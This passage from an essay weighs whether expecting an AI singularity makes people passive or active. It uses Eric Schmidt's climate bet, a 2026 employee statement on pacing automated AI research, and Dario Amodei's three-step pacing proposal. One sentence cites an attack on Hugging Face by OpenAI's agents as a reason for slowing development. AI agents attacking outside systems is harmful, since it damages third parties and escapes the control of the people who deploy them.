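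This resembles the behaviour that Chow and colleagues predicted, but a worker who expects a layoff may save less simply because there will be less to save. People can also fear unemployment without expecting a singularity, and the answers describe what people expected to do in the coming year, not what they did.

Education and careers raise the same difficulty. If applications for a six-year degree fell, some people might have decided not to apply because they expected a singularity before they graduated, and others because they expected only a worse job market. Researchers would have to ask prospective students about both expectations and follow them over several years. Aaronson describes his graduate students as morose but doesn't say whether any of them gave up mathematics, so his account doesn't help much.

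### Eric Schmidt's bet on AI and the climate

The clearest public example of leaving a problem to AI comes from Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. At a 2024 conference of a think tank he funds, an interviewer asked him whether the world could power AI and still meet its climate goals. According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, he replied that the world would miss those goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it". He admitted that AI's energy use would be a problem, but said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

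Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers* reports that, in the rest of his answer, Schmidt wanted better batteries and power lines to limit the damage. He also expected companies to save energy to avoid large electricity bills, but thought AI's needs would swamp such gains. In Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*, he calls AI "an alien intelligence" and says that conservation won't be enough. So he supported some measures to limit the damage but opposed holding back AI to save energy, partly because he thought AI might solve the problem later.

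Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* replied that he was in effect excusing the technology industry from responsibility for its growing emissions. On its reading, he offered only two futures, one in which the world misses its climate targets without AI and one in which it emits even more but has AI to help.

That criticism addresses the weakest part of the argument. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, so missing a climate target by a little does less harm than missing it by a lot. Expecting to miss the target is therefore no reason to emit more. Companies also have a third option, which is to build data centres only as fast as they can supply them with clean power.

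Judging the bet also requires odds, and the reports of Schmidt's answer don't include any. If the extra data centres are certain to add 2 units of emissions, and AI has some chance of later saving 10, the bet lowers emissions on average only if that chance is above 20 percent. Schmidt may well have thought it was higher. But the later saving counts only if it wouldn't have happened with slower AI development.

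This is still only anecdotal evidence of passivity. An influential person has used expected help from AI as an argument against a present restriction, but that expectation may not have caused his view. He has long promoted AI and might have opposed restrictions even if he had expected no help with the climate. We also don't know whether any company built a data centre because of what he said.

### The calls to pace AI in 2026

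In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

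One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" in his personal comment. His belief in an explosion gave him a reason to act. He thought nobody would stop alone, so he concluded that developers had to coordinate to slow down.

The request was modest, though. The statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI responded that the world would need to slow AI's progress "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Employees also risk little by signing a statement that their own chief executive or chief scientist has signed.

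Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that the evaluators can check safety practices from within.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
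3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators by November. He also suggested legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

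Amodei is an especially useful case because he expects AI to save people as well as endanger them. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a strong reason to hurry. Yet he was willing to give up a year or two of progress for safety. He also rejects the idle argument about fate. In his November essay, he criticises people who imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

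But expectation alone doesn't explain his proposals. His two stated reasons are the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had already happened, and his view that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it helps to build its successors. He also runs a company that sells AI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing while he called for restraint. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees that frontier AI development needs pacing. Outlook India adds that neither Altman's support nor Elon Musk's was a full endorsement of the plan, and that companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems.

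People outside the industry may react differently. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they favour talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, predictions of catastrophe make most people neither more nor less active.

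We cannot tell from this activity whether work on AI took money and time away from other problems. If a malaria researcher leaves her laboratory to work on AI safety, she counts as a success for mobilisation, but the laboratory has lost a researcher. Most people who signed the July statement already worked on AI, so their signing took little away from malaria research, but it is also no evidence about donors, officials or students who might have chosen between the two. To find out, someone would have to track how much money and working time those people gave to each problem before and after they came to expect a singularity, and compare them with similar people who never did.
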